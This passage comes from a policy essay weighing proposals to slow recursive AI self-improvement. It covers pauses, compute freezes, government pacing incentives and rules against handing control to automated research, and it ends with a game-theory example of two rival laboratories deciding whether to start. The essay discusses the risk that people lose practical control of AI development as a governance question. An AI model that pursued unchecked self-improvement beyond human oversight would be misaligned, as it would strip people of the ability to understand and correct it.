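The more ambitious proposal is to slow research itself. Amodei's essay of 12 September urged developers to "slow the pace" at which they improve their models' capabilities. OpenAI took a similar position that month. *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* (Business Today) quotes the company's statement that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement isn't happening today and that nobody should pursue it "unless and until it can be done safely". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted development to go only as fast as confidence in safety allows (Kumari, 2026, *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*). He also expected that voluntary frameworks might have to become mandatory standards. More than 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to support international work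 on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

All of this concerns laboratories, and it aims at the premise that an improvement is available at a bearable cost. How much time a slowdown buys depends on its form. For the laboratory in Gan's scenario, which finishes in 18 months at full speed, the same equation gives these results under different limits:

| Limit | Months to finish |
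|---|---|
| None | 18.0 |
| Six-month pause at the start, while chips keep accumulating | 20.4 |
| Share for capability research cut from 50% to 25% | 22.1 |
| Computation for capability research frozen at its starting amount | 31.7 |

The six-month pause delays the finish by less than two and a half months, because the laboratory returns to work with twice as many chips. The remaining research then takes about 14 months instead of 18, so people have less time to react to each new model. This is a serious objection to short pauses. It applies much less to a freeze on the amount of computation used for research, although the laboratory could later break the freeze and use all the chips it had bought in the meantime.

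Christiano thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management they need to slow down later, when it matters more. Based on the figures in the table, an early pause would be valuable mostly for what people accomplish during it.

Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, are less sure. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, they point out that slower progress could delay new medicines and other large benefits. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, adds that a government might regulate badly or concentrate power in a few companies. They don't claim to know whether the benefits of pacing outweigh the harm. In the form of pacing they prefer, the government would specify when automated research becomes dangerous, and past that point it would give companies incentives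 to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to wider use of existing AI. This would directly limit how companies allocate resources. Judging by the table, the shift would have to be large to slow research much, though it could still reduce risk by providing more resources for safety work.

*Iron Makes Iron* (2026), an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, supports laws that keep people in practical control of how AI companies develop new models. But it objects that fear of losing this control has turned into suspicion of any use of AI to improve AI, a long-standing practice in the field. Limits on all such use could block progress in areas such as biomedicine and ignore the effects on economic growth and national security. The distinction between using AI in research and handing over control is reasonable, and a rule against handing over control would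 leave most of today's research alone. The rule would be harder to apply to a laboratory where people still approve every decision but no longer have time to understand what they approve.

Rivals complicate any decision to hold back from self-improvement. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that researchers lack even a clear framework for thinking about how recursive self-improvement would turn out, and analyses the choice to start it when another party faces the same choice. As a simple example, suppose two laboratories each get 60 units if neither starts. If only one starts, it gets 100 and its rival gets 20. If both start, each gets 60. But each start carries a separate risk of a disaster that leaves both with nothing, so whether a laboratory should expect to gain by starting depends on how large it thinks that risk is.

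Whatever its rival does, a laboratory does better by starting if the risk is below 40% and by waiting if it is above about 67%. Between those levels, it should do what it expects its rival to do. Verification could keep both laboratories waiting in that middle range, but below 40% they would also need penalties. The laboratories may also disagree about the risk. If one puts it at 10%, it will start. A rival that puts the risk at 50% and knows the first laboratory's estimate will then start too, because by its own estimate starting is worth 15 units and waiting only 10.
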